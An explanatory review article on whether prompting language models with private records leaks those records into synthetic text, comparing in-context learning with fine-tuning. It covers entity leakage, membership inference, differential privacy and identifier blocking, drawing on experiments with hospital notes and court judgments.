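# Does in-context learning leak private examples? Names that return without their original contexts

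## Private records in a prompt, private records in training, and what counts as a leak

Synthetic text is text that a language model writes to stand in for real records. A hospital that cannot share its doctors' notes with outside researchers can have a model write new notes in the same style, about the same illnesses, and share those instead. The model needs real notes to imitate, so the hospital can either put a few in the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it starts to write, or train the model further on all of them. Either way, the model receives details about real patients, and some of those details may appear in the new notes.

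The demand comes largely from organisations that hold many records but have few people who can build software with them. Ramesh, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, give the example of child protection agencies, which typically have no AI specialists and so must send their files to contractors or academics. Signing a data agreement with each team exposes the raw files to more people and rules out a public test set for comparing many teams' methods. Redaction is laborious, does not fully prevent re-identification, and removes details that some tools need, such as the contact details of someone who might take in a child. In medicine, Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text*, reviewed 94 articles and found that demand also arises because rare diseases leave too few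 notes to learn from and legal agreements between institutions take a long time. They concluded that privacy remains the main challenge, even when the model has learned only from notes without names.

A record isn't safe just because a machine wrote it. Text generated by prompting could reveal the people whose records were in the prompt, and the risk could be higher or lower than with a model trained on the same records. When Ramesh and colleagues tried both methods on hospital notes, prompting tended to reproduce identifiers but seldom the words around them. Researchers can interpret that result quite differently, partly because "leak" has several meanings.

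### Two routes from one note

Take an invented clinic note:

> Teresa Lindqvist, 52, came to the Harrow Lane clinic on 14 March. She drives the school bus in Ashby. We changed her HIV medication because of dizziness.

Her name is a direct identifier, a detail that points to one person by itself. Her age, job and town are quasi-identifiers. Each fits many people, but Ashby probably has only one school bus driver aged 52. Quasi-identifiers can be hard to spot in free text: Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues mention a remark that the press had reported a patient's accident, which is enough for a reader with a newspaper archive. A name, place, date, number or organisation that can help to identify someone is an entity, and the words around it in the original record are its context. (Machine-learning papers also use "context" for everything a model receives as input. That input is the prompt.)

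The first route is in-context learning, adapting a model by putting worked examples in its prompt. The clinic pastes in Teresa's note and perhaps nine others, each under a label such as the diagnosis, then adds one more label and asks for a note to match. The model writes the new note piece by piece. It computes a probability for every possible next piece from the prompt and what it has written so far, so Teresa's note is part of the input at every step. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its predictions, do not change. *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual number of examples as five to fifty. To produce thousands of notes, the clinic repeats the procedure with the same private examples or new ones.

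The second route is fine-tuning, in which the clinic trains the model further on all its notes, perhaps 40,000 of them. For each note, the training software compares the model's predictions with the words that follow and shifts the weights slightly to make those words more probable. After several passes through the notes, the clinic gives the model only a label and samples new notes from it. Teresa's note is no longer in the prompt, so whatever remains of it is in the weights.

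With in-context learning, the prompt contains the private data word for word at each run, and the clinic can delete it afterwards. A note that never enters a prompt cannot leak this way. With fine-tuning, every note has some influence on the weights, which lasts as long as the clinic keeps the model. This difference alone does not show that either route is safer. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Privacy* that a prompt holds only a few examples, so each has a large effect on the output. Fine-tuning spreads the influence over many more records, but repeated passes over a fairly small collection make the model more likely to memorise them.

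What an outsider can see also matters. The clinic might publish only a file of synthetic notes, so that no outsider can query the model. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, count this as an advantage of releasing only text, because it rules out attacks that rely on carefully crafted queries. Or the clinic might run a live system. Romijnders and colleagues describe an assistant that reads a whole inbox to answer one new email, and a service agent that learns from earlier customers' conversations while it helps the next one. Fine-tuned generators are also becoming available for live queries. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, report that vendors of synthetic tables used to hand over a single dataset and discard the model, but now increasingly let customers query the model itself.

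In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much access to a fine-tuned model helps an attacker. They planted canaries, which are unique, invented strings hidden in private data to test whether they leak. One attacker could query the model and read the probabilities it assigned to words, while the other had only the synthetic text. A canary had to occur eight times as often in the training data to be as exposed to the second attacker as to the first. Finding little leakage in a published synthetic file therefore doesn't show that a chatbot built on the same records is safe.

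### Four things called a leak

Suppose the clinic's synthetic file contains a note about a Teresa Lindqvist, aged 31, with a sprained ankle. The name is real and the rest is invented. This is called entity leakage, where an entity from a private example appears in the output. A computer can easily count such cases by searching the output for every name in the originals, but a match does not prove that the model copied the name. A model that writes thousands of notes will produce some real patients' names by chance, especially common ones. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports how often synthetic text contains detectable personal details as a rough indicator, and does not assume that each of them came from the private data.

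It is worse if the synthetic note describes a Teresa Lindqvist who drives the school bus in Ashby and has changed her HIV medication. The entity now appears with its original context, so a stranger who reads the file learns her diagnosis. Ramesh and colleagues measured this separately because they reasoned that an entity carries some risk on its own and more when its context appears with it. In the most extreme case, the model reproduces the whole note, which privacy researchers call reconstruction.

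Other leaks involve no copied text that a search would find. In membership inference, an attacker works out from a model's output whether a given record was among its private examples. In the standard test, the attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was used. This can still be harmful, depending on where the examples came from. If the clinic took them all from its addiction programme, anyone who can show that Teresa's note was among them learns that she was in the programme, even if her note never mentions it.

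Finally, an outsider may learn an attribute of the person. A neighbour knows that Teresa is 52 and drives the school bus, and finds a synthetic note about an unnamed 52-year-old bus driver in Ashby who takes HIV medication. The neighbour has learned what the clinic meant to keep private, even without a name. Measuring this kind of leak requires a baseline. If the synthetic notes show that a certain drug often causes dizziness, anyone who knows that Teresa takes it learns something about her, but they would have learned the same if the clinic had left her note out. Ganev and De Cristofaro count only what the output reveals about a person because her own record was included. Attributes can also leak through clues that a human reader can't see. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, inferred attributes such as health conditions from a model's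 routine answers, even though nothing was copied.

### How researchers measure membership inference

Of the four, membership inference has the most developed measures. Meeus and colleagues favour it because it is simple, and because a system that resists it also resists attribute inference and reconstruction. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) sets it up as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the sample or a new one from the same source. The attacker has to say which it is. The game works equally well with records in a prompt.

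The attacker scores each record by how likely it is that the system used it, then flags every record above a chosen cut-off. Suppose the clinic put four notes in the prompt and left out four similar ones. The attacker scores the used notes 9, 7, 4 and 2, and the unused notes 6, 5, 3 and 1. With a cut-off of 6.5, the attacker flags only the notes that scored 9 and 7, both of which were used. The true-positive rate, the share of used notes that the attacker flags, is 50%. The false-positive rate, the share of unused notes that the attacker flags, is zero. Lowering the cut-off to 3.5 raises the true-positive rate to 75%, but it also raises the false-positive rate to 50%.

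To summarize the results across all cut-offs, researchers plot the first rate against the second and take the area under the curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen used note scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. In the example, the used note scores higher in eleven of the sixteen possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.69. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Meeus and colleagues achieved similar AUCs from synthetic text alone, with 0.71 on film reviews and 0.66 on news articles. They had planted each target record several times to strengthen the signal, so an ordinary record that occurs once should be harder to detect.

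Carlini and colleagues object to relying on the AUC because an average can hide severe privacy loss for a few people. An attack that identifies one patient in a thousand with certainty and guesses blindly about the rest has an AUC barely above 0.5, yet those few patients have no privacy left. Conversely, a simple attack on an image classifier was right 60% of the time overall but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training data, so it could not confidently expose anyone. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and recent work such as *LeakBoost* (2026) still does so.

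### What differential privacy promises

These tests show what a particular attacker managed. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on what any attacker could manage. Let F be the whole process that turns private records into an output, including its random choices. Let D be a collection of records, and D′ the same collection with one record removed or changed. F is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

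Pr[F(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[F(D′) in S] + δ.

Adding Teresa's note can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ for failure. A smaller ε means a tighter limit. The inequality must hold for every pair, including D and D′ exchanged, so her note cannot make an outcome much less likely either. Engineers usually achieve this limit by adding noise during training or while the model generates text.

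Ramesh and colleagues used ε = 8 for most of their private fine-tuning and ε = 4 for comparison, with δ at one in 100,000. The limit loosens very quickly as ε grows. Suppose that, without Teresa's note, the process would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of printing her name next to the word HIV. The third column below gives the highest chance the guarantee permits once her note is included. The fourth takes S to be all the outputs that lead an attacker to conclude that her note was used, so the inequality caps the true-positive rate at e^ε times the false-positive rate. Both columns leave out δ, which is too small here to matter.

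| ε | e^ε | A chance of 1 in 10,000 can rise to | Highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2.7 | 0.027% | 0.27% |
| 4 | about 55 | 0.55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | about 2,981 | 30% | practically no limit |

These are upper bounds, and real attacks may fall far below them. Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε below ten reasonable and values below one strong. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) calls the theoretical guarantee essentially vacuous at ε of 7 or more, but notes that systems with such values withstand the best practical attacks. So ε = 8 may well protect people, but the evidence has to come from testing, because the inequality alone guarantees very little.

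The definition limits the change that a record makes but does not forbid any particular words, so a common name that the model would have written anyway can still appear. It also protects whatever the clinic counts as one record. If each note is a record and Teresa has eight, a guarantee of ε = 1 per note weakens to ε = 8 for her. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting all of a person's records together where possible, but that would still miss, for example, a mention of Teresa's diagnosis in her brother's note, which counts as his record.

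## The 2024 test on hospital notes: identifiers came back, their surroundings mostly did not

Ramesh and colleagues mainly wanted to test fine-tuning with differential privacy. Earlier researchers had reported promising results with it, but some had used public internet text that the models might already have been trained on. Ramesh and colleagues wanted to try it on records that an organisation would need to protect. They added in-context learning to see what a much larger model could do and whether fine-tuning is necessary at all. Their paper reports the prompting result in only a few sentences.

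### The notes and the models

The hospital notes came from MIMIC-III, a research database with over two million notes on more than 40,000 patients of a Boston hospital. Before the database was released, software replaced the identifiers in the notes with bracketed tags, such as `[**Hospital1 18**]` for a hospital's name. The notes also carry codes from ICD-9, a standard list of medical conditions with thousands of codes. Ramesh and colleagues kept only notes with at least one of the ten most common codes, which left 44,215 notes for training.

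They fine-tuned Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small open model with 1.3 billion weights, in three passes through these notes. They put a line of labels before each note, giving the patient's diagnoses, sex and ethnicity. *SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025), a later toolkit from the same group, gives an example: high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, female, white. The 2024 team trained one version without differential privacy and two with it, at ε = 8 and ε = 4, using DP-SGD, which clips each record's influence on the weights and adds noise. They then sampled about 31,000 notes from each version.

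For in-context learning, Ramesh and colleagues used a different model, BioMistral-7B. Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (*BioMistral*, 2024) built it by further training a general instruction-following model on three billion tokens (words or parts of words) of medical research papers. Ramesh and colleagues prompted it with real notes under the same kind of labels. The number of examples varied, because every label of the new note had to occur in at least one of them. The larger model was slow to run, so they stopped at 19,640 notes.

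Ramesh and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a second collection of notes, written by caseworkers in one US county about families in child protection. These notes still contained real names. The researchers could keep them only on a single secure server, which was not powerful enough to run the larger model, so they never tested prompting on records with real names.

### Counting entities and the words around them

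Ramesh and colleagues first measured the share of real entities that reappeared in the synthetic notes. If the real notes held 1,000 different entities and 50 of them appeared in the synthetic notes, the share would be 5%. For the hospital notes, where the entities were the tags, they showed separate shares for names, locations, hospitals, dates, and phone and other numbers in a bar chart without printed values. Every bar is below 10%, and they concluded from the chart that the prompted model tends to reproduce entities. *SynthTextEval* gives overall figures for hospital notes of 4.8% without differential privacy and 3.8% at ε = 8, but no figure for prompting. By this measure, differential privacy removed only about a fifth of the leakage.

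The second measure tests whether an entity returns with its context. Ramesh and colleagues took each entity with one to four of the words around it and counted the different combinations that occurred in both the real and the synthetic notes. In Teresa Lindqvist's invented note from the previous section, "came to the Harrow Lane clinic" is one combination. If that phrase also appeared in the synthetic notes, it would add one to the count, however often it recurred.

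The table gives their counts for the hospital notes. The last two columns correct for the prompted model writing less text.

| Method | Synthetic notes | Real entity contexts in them | Scaled to 31,020 notes | As a share of tagged phrases generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without DP | 31,020 | 16,271 | 16,271 | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31,020 | 10,312 | 10,312 | 2.6% |
| Fine-tuning, ε = 4 | 31,020 | 8,934 | 8,934 | not reported |
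| In-context learning | 19,640 | 3,761 | about 5,940 | 1.2% |

The scaled figure for prompting is 3,761 × 31,020 ÷ 19,640, or about 5,940. This is still a third lower than the count at ε = 4. It is probably too high, because the measure counts each context once, and a model repeats contexts more often as it writes more notes.

The prompted model generated about 16 tagged phrases per note, compared with about 12 for the fine-tuned models. Its count was low because it put different words around the identifiers, not because it avoided them.

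The paper's appendix contains a misprint. It lists an overlap ratio, the number of copied contexts divided by a total number of phrases, as 0.0314 for ε = 8, but the counts in the same row give 0.00314. The misprinted value would make the private model six times leakier than the non-private one, whose ratio is 0.00504. The ratio also does not correct for the amount of text generated, because the totals are all close to 3.2 million.

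### Whether the notes were any use

The low count of copied contexts for prompting matters only if the synthetic notes are usable, because a model that wrote nonsense would also copy few contexts. Ramesh and colleagues tested whether the notes were usable by training other models on them and scoring those models on real notes. They used F1, which penalises both missed and wrong answers and reaches 1 for a perfect result.

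One task was to work out which of the ten diagnosis codes belonged to a note. A classifier trained on real notes scored 0.67, averaged over the codes. Classifiers trained on synthetic notes scored 0.61 when the notes came from the non-private fine-tuned model, 0.47 when they came from prompting, and 0.40 when they came from the model at ε = 8.

The other task was coreference, deciding which phrases in a note refer to the same person or thing, such as "Teresa Lindqvist" and "she". This needs text that stays consistent from sentence to sentence. Labelling thousands of synthetic notes by hand would have taken too long, so Ramesh and colleagues used an existing model to label them. Among the synthetic notes, those made by prompting scored highest, at 0.588, compared with 0.443 for fine-tuning without differential privacy and 0.438 for fine-tuning at ε = 8. They also beat real notes labelled by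 the same model (0.552), but not real notes labelled by people (0.703).

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the larger model wrote more coherent notes but followed the labels less closely. So useless text does not explain the low context count, but style may partly explain it. A fine-tuned model picks up a hospital's stock phrases, and many of the contexts it shares with the real notes could be routine wording, such as "was transferred to" before a hospital's name. A model that writes in its own style will share fewer of these phrases, whether or not they reveal anything.

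### The canary test and why its authors distrust it

Ramesh and colleagues also ran the usual canary test, though only on the fine-tuned models. For the hospital notes they wrote four sentences that contained an invented name, address, phone number and email address. They added each sentence to the training notes 1, 10 or 100 times. For each canary they also generated 10,000 alternative sequences and ranked the canary among them by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. A canary that ranks near first place, with a low perplexity, is one that the model has probably memorised. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round and treats low perplexity as the safer result.)

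With 100 copies and no differential privacy, the phone number and email address both ranked first and the street address fifth. At ε = 8 they dropped to 818th, 1,410th and 3,967th, which looks like strong protection. But the name rose from 4,628th to 3,356th, so the model with differential privacy exposed it more by rank, though less by perplexity, which rose from 35.8 to 53.2.

A canary planted once is the closest match to an ordinary patient whose details occur in one note, and the results for these canaries were inconsistent. Compared with their ranks under a non-private model never trained on the canaries, the address ranked higher, the email address ranked lower and the name hardly changed rank.

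Ramesh and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting the test. The rank is easy to skew because it depends heavily on which alternatives the tester generates. More importantly, the test did not predict what the models wrote. On the hospital notes, differential privacy raised the perplexity of every planted canary, yet the model at ε = 8 still produced more than 10,000 real entity contexts. The researchers therefore put more weight on the entity counts, which are also the only leakage measure they applied to prompting.

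### Why entities still came out of the private models

Their main explanation is tokenization, the way models divide text into pieces. According to *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), standard software typically breaks each MIMIC-III tag into several tokens. "Hospital" recurs throughout the notes and 18 appears in many other places, so a model can learn every piece of `[**Hospital1 18**]` from thousands of notes and put the pieces together itself. DP-SGD does little to prevent this, because it limits only what each note contributes. The same can happen with real names. If several clients of a child protection agency are called Teresa and several others Lindqvist, a model could write "Teresa Lindqvist" without having learned much from her own file.

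This explanation also means that some of the 10,312 contexts at ε = 8 are probably not leaks in the sense that differential privacy defines, because the model would have written the same tag whichever note the hospital had left out. Ramesh and colleagues still call the risk substantial. A real name in a published file is awkward for its owner however it got there, but the counts can't show whether the model took a name from one person's record or assembled it from common parts.

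Their second explanation is that the guarantee covered each note rather than each person, so it was weaker for anyone with several notes. MIMIC-III as a whole has roughly 50 notes per patient, and in child protection the same person can appear in several cases. Protecting all of a person's records together would need more computing power or make the synthetic text less useful. Ramesh and colleagues add that some sensitive tokens may have been in the models' original training data, which careful fine-tuning cannot undo.

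Results on the child-protection notes suggest that tags are an especially hard case for differential privacy. Fine-tuning at ε = 8 cut copied contexts by 69% on those notes, from 4,970 to 1,555, but by only 37% on the hospital notes. (An appendix table gives higher counts for the child-protection notes, 6,307 and 2,448, which is a 61% cut.) One possible reason is that real names probably share fewer parts with one another than numbered tags do, although the two collections differ in many other ways. Some names still appeared in the synthetic notes. Ramesh and colleagues followed eight hand-picked names, and most but not all became rarer with differential privacy, even at ε = 4. Without it, a few appeared more often in the synthetic notes than in the real ones.

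### What limits the finding on prompting

The comparison changes both the model and the method. BioMistral-7B has more than five times as many weights as the fine-tuned model, and its makers trained it on medical papers, starting from a model that follows instructions. Any of these differences could affect how much it copies. Ramesh and colleagues also ran it with a "penalty-alpha" of 0.6, a setting they do not list for the fine-tuned models. In one common method of generating text, this setting makes a model less likely to repeat earlier text, including the prompt, so it worked against copying if it was active. They averaged the usefulness scores over three runs but give no error ranges for the leakage counts.

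A further difficulty is that a returned "name" in this experiment may be a surgeon, a ward or an ordinary word. Neamatullah (2006), in *De-Identification of Free-Text Medical Records*, lists doctors, relatives, hospital wards and companies, as well as patients, among the things the tags can stand for. Only 10.2% of the MIMIC-III notes examined in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021) mention a patient's first or last name. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025) points out that the general NAME tag can even hide a place or a thing. Some tags hide nothing identifying. About a quarter of the items that Neamatullah's software flagged were false alarms, and *De-identification of Patient Notes with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) put the figure at 15% in a sample of MIMIC discharge summaries.

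A generated date can match a real one by chance. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* explains that each patient's dates were shifted by a random amount, so that every hospital stay falls between 2100 and 2200. That century has only about 36,500 days, and there were 44,215 training notes, many of which must contain several dates. A model that writes any date in the range therefore has a fair chance of matching a real note by accident. Ramesh and colleagues could have measured how often this happens by, for example, counting matches with real notes that they had used neither in training nor in a prompt, but they report no such control.

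Some of the notes may also have been in the models' training data. The terms of MIMIC-III forbid using its notes to train public models, but Ramesh and colleagues accept that some may have been included indirectly. *EarlyDx* (2026) makes this hard to dismiss. It gave language models the first half of the findings in a MIMIC radiology report and compared their continuations with the real ending and with an unrelated report. Two proprietary models matched a small fraction of the ten-token sequences in the real ending and none in the unrelated report. The longest match was only twelve tokens, which could be standard phrasing, so the test neither established memorisation nor ruled out earlier exposure. It did not include either of the models that Ramesh and colleagues used, but if BioMistral's training data did contain some of the notes, some of its matches may have come from there rather than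 from the prompt.

Four words is also a short context. In Teresa's note, twenty words separate her surname from "HIV". If a synthetic note copied hers in full, the measure would register only a few short phrases around her name, clinic and town, with no sign that her diagnosis had been copied too. A paraphrase that revealed the diagnosis might not register at all. The low count for prompting shows that the model seldom repeated the words right next to a tag, but not how often a reader could have connected a tag with a medical fact further on.

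The most serious gap is that Ramesh and colleagues do not report how many of the 44,215 notes they put in prompts, since prompting could leak only those notes. Fine-tuning without differential privacy used all 2,935,955 different entity contexts in the full set, and 0.55% came back. If the prompts together also covered the full set, 0.13% came back from prompting. If they covered only a tenth of the contexts, the share could be as high as 1.3%, more than twice the figure for fine-tuning. Prompting would then have been more dangerous for the patients whose notes were in the prompts, even though it leaked less in total. Zhao and Field (2025), in *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text*, later counted only the identifiers in the prompt itself, using court cases and a small model. On average, 30.9% of those identifiers came back, along with much of the surrounding wording.

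## The case that prompting is the smaller and more controllable risk

Zhao and Field measured that 30.9% as a baseline, using prompts with no safeguards. They cut the figure to zero by adding lists of identifiers to the prompts and blocking those identifiers in the output. That result is the main evidence for the view that prompting is a smaller risk than fine-tuning, and one that an organisation can control.

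### The argument and who makes it

One argument for prompting is that it leaves nothing of a record in the model's weights. *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2024) applies this to deletion requests. If Teresa Lindqvist asks the clinic to delete her note, a clinic that only prompts can drop it from the pool of possible examples and pick another if hers was in use. If it chose its examples by comparing all its notes, it must also check whether it would have chosen differently without hers. A clinic that fine-tuned a model on her note has to retrain at least part of its system. But prompting takes more computation per question, because the model has to read the examples every time. On one set of questions about sport, Muresanu and colleagues found that prompting with two examples took less computation overall only if the model answered fewer than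 about 5,200 questions per deletion request. Neither method lets the clinic recall synthetic notes it has already published.

Changing a model's weights can also have side effects. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, fine-tuned models on 3,000 office-assistant exchanges in which the assistant used any information it could reach without asking first. None of the exchanges violated anyone's privacy, yet the models' accuracy fell by 70% on average on 493 scenarios that test whether a model shares personal details appropriately. Putting up to 256 examples of similar behaviour in the prompt caused no statistically significant drop. Fine-tuning on exchanges in which the assistant did ask first caused almost no drop, so the damage depends on the data. The risk matters for a live assistant that handles other people's details, but much less for a clinic that publishes only a file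 of notes.

Zhao and Field make the rest of the argument. They reason that a model prompted with three records can copy only a small set of private details, whereas a fine-tuned model has learned from every record in the collection. The organisation can list these details before the model starts and forbid every item on the list. Zhao and Field expect this to protect people at least as well as the method that found the identifiers, apart from small slips that a filter can catch.

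They prefer prompting where an organisation trusts its detection of identifiers and does not mind if other details get through, but they judge a form of fine-tuning to be the best balance of privacy and usefulness. They don't conclude that prompting is safer overall, so the broader claim is an inference from their results, the point about weights, and the low count of copied contexts in the 2024 hospital test. But the limit of three records applies to each output, so a clinic that generates thousands of notes may still expose thousands of patients.

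### Listing the identifiers and blocking them

Zhao and Field worked mainly with 1,014 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, in which experts had marked the personal identifiers by hand. They used Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, the same small model that Ramesh and colleagues had fine-tuned. Their method has four steps:

1. Pick three real documents.
2. Before each one, put a list of its identifiers, grouped by type. Zhao and Field call this list a control code. For Teresa's note it might read "PERSON: Teresa Lindqvist; LOCATION: Harrow Lane, Ashby; DATE: 14 March".
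3. At the end of the prompt, add a fourth list with invented entries, such as "Ms Elliot Carson" and "16 June 2007", and no document after it.
4. Let the model continue. In the prompt, each list comes before a document that contains its entries, so the model tends to write a document around the invented ones.

Blocking is an optional addition to the fourth step. The software converts the real identifiers into tokens and sets each token's probability to zero while the model writes, so the model cannot select them.

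For comparison, Zhao and Field used prefix tuning, a light form of fine-tuning. It trains a small set of extra numbers, equivalent to 20 tokens, placed before every input, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model can probably memorise less this way than if all its weights were trained. They trained the prefix on real lists paired with their matching documents, then gave the model invented lists. Because the fine-tuned model also used lists, the fair comparison is with prompting that includes lists, not plain prompting.

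A second version, fine-tuning with masking, adds a penalty of −log[P / (P + P₀)] for each identifier during training, where P and P₀ are the probabilities that the tuned and original models give to the real identifier. Zhao and Field describe this as pushing the two models apart on private words. As printed, however, the penalty is smallest when P is large, so it rewards the model for predicting the real identifier. This may be harmless, because the real list is part of the input during training and the model may learn to take names from whatever list it receives.

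### What came out

Zhao and Field measure entity leakage both as the share of outputs that contain at least one private entity and as the share of private entities that leak. The second measure cannot be used to rank prompting and fine-tuning, because for prompting they calculate it from the three documents in each prompt, and for fine-tuning they calculate it from the whole training set.

They also use ROUGE, which measures how much wording two texts share; a higher score means more copying. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words that occur in both texts. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, even with other words in between, and compares its length with the length of each text. For example, "She drives the school bus in Ashby" and "He drives the school van in Ashby" share "drives the school … in Ashby", which is five words out of seven, so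 ROUGE-L is 0.71. Three of the six word pairs match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.5.

The table gives the results when the lists were complete and only direct identifiers counted as private. The hospital notes are again from MIMIC-III.

| Method | Court cases: outputs with a private entity | Court cases: private entities leaked | Court cases: ROUGE-L | Hospital notes: outputs with a private entity | Hospital notes: private entities leaked | Hospital notes: ROUGE-L |
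|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 50.0% | 30.89% | 0.43 | 22.3% | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| Prompting with lists | 3.25% | 0.36% | 0.31 | 5.6% | 1.8% | 0.41 |
| Prompting with lists and blocking | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.36 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with lists | 3.94% | 0.35% | 0.13 | 9.7% | 2.3% | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuning with lists and masking | 2.56% | 0.39% | 0.10 | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.09 |

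Plain prompting did very badly. In the example Zhao and Field print, the model wrote out one of the three court records twice, with the real case number, applicant, lawyer and date. Adding the lists made leaks rarer and smaller. Dividing the share of entities by the share of outputs suggests that with plain prompting, a leaking output contained about 62% of the identifiers in its prompt, compared with 11% with lists.

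Without blocking, prompting has at most a modest lead over fine-tuning. The two leaked about equally often on the court cases. The gap was wider on the hospital notes, but Zhao and Field give no error ranges for those. Training with DP-SGD at ε = 8, tested only on the court cases, leaked less often than either, in 1.56% of outputs. Only blocking gave prompting a clear advantage, but it also made the text less realistic. On the court cases, it lowered MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles real text overall, from 0.78 to 0.66, where 1 is best.

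Blocking can also fail. The model uses different tokens for "apple" and "Apple", so a name can still appear in a form that the software did not anticipate, even though Zhao and Field blocked several versions of each name. They found more leakage when they repeated the two protected versions of prompting on a larger model, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, which leaked in 6.51% of outputs with lists alone and in 3.55% with blocking. They think the larger model had probably memorised some of these public judgments in its original training. That might explain the 6.51%, but not the 3.55%, because a blocked token has zero probability wherever the model learned it. Unblocked spellings or token sequences are a more likely cause.

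Zhao and Field suggest a simple remedy that they did not use in the results above, which is to search each finished text for the listed identifiers and regenerate any text that contains one. At a rate of 3.55%, the software would have to replace about one text in 28. A clinic could search a fine-tuned model's output in the same way, but the list would have to cover every patient in the collection, so it would rule out many common names and ordinary words that are also surnames. A list for three patients rules out very little, so prompting is easier to control in this respect.

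### Fewer names, more of the original wording

Fine-tuning produced less overlap with the original records than prompting did, as measured by ROUGE. On the court cases, ROUGE-L was 0.31 for prompting with lists and 0.13 for fine-tuning, and the gap was wider on the hospital notes. Blocking slightly increased the overlap. A prompted model could therefore give Teresa an invented name and keep the sentences about her job and her HIV medication. Zhao and Field conclude that fine-tuning better protects details that nobody has marked as identifying. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* similarly warns that rephrasing a record does little to prevent membership inference because the meaning survives.

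Some of the overlap is harmless. The court's judgments open with a set formula about an application under Article 34 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and any good imitation will repeat it. The fine-tuned model's low score may also partly reflect poor imitation, because text that doesn't resemble its source will share few words with it, whether or not the method protects anyone. Fine-tuning scored higher than prompting on MAUVE (0.82 against 0.78), but the one example of its output that Zhao and Field print is a short account of a car crash, which does not resemble a judgment, though a single example proves little.

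### Finding every identifier

Software can block only the identifiers that someone has found. Few organisations have expert-annotated records, so Zhao and Field repeated the court-case test with Presidio, Microsoft's free detection software, and checked the output against the experts' annotations. Blocked prompting now leaked in 0.77% of outputs, compared with 4.24% for fine-tuning. This comparison makes prompting look safer than it is, because some of the prompted outputs were empty or only a few words long. The average share of entities leaked was 0.67%, so the few outputs that leaked must have contained most of the direct identifiers in their prompts.

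Presidio is a weak detector by current standards. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on invented medical and legal questions and found F1 scores of 0.27 and 0.29. GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 0.70 and 0.59 on the same texts. The results with automatic detection would probably be better today.

How much detection software helps depends on the notes. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes and a language model that runs on a single graphics card. The combination found 98.9% of the identifiers in a set of nursing notes and 95.3% in a set of discharge summaries. The nursing notes averaged fewer than one identifier each, so a prompt with three of them would rarely contain one that the software had missed. The discharge summaries averaged 59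 each, so a prompt with three of them would contain about 176, of which the software would miss about eight. Almost all its misses were names. A missed name does not always leak, but it is absent from both the list in the prompt and the block list, so the model has no cue to replace it.

Human annotators miss identifiers too. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) had language models search 100 notes from a children's cancer service that trained annotators had already marked. The models flagged 414 items that the annotators had not. An expert checked 49 of these and confirmed every one. They were local terms that an outsider would overlook, such as a hospital's abbreviation or the name of one of its buildings.

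Detectors may also miss the people who are easiest to recognise. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI's free detector, Privacy Filter, can miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional customs. They warn users not to treat it as a guarantee of anonymity.

### Jobs, places and rare facts

Prompting looks worse when quasi-identifiers, which in the court cases include dates, places, job titles and diagnoses, also count as private. Counting both kinds of identifier, Zhao and Field found leaks in 27.31% of outputs from prompting with lists and 2.74% from fine-tuning. Blocking cut the figure for prompting to 0.89%, but only because experts had marked every detail. When Presidio marked the details and only quasi-identifiers counted, blocked prompting leaked in 13.21% of outputs and fine-tuning in 7.21%. This last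 case, where fine-tuning leaked less, is closest to the situation of an organisation without expert annotators.

The fine-tuning figures are suspiciously low, however. Nearly every judgment mentions a country, a city or a date, so the quasi-identifiers in a thousand judgments should include many of these. A model that writes convincing judgments should match one far more often than 2.74% of the time. That rate is even lower than the 3.94% for direct identifiers alone, although searching the same text for more entities cannot produce fewer matches. Zhao and Field presumably generated new text with longer lists, and that text may have resembled judgments less. The tenfold advantage of fine-tuning is therefore doubtful. Even so, unblocked prompting repeated details from its prompt in more than a quarter of outputs.

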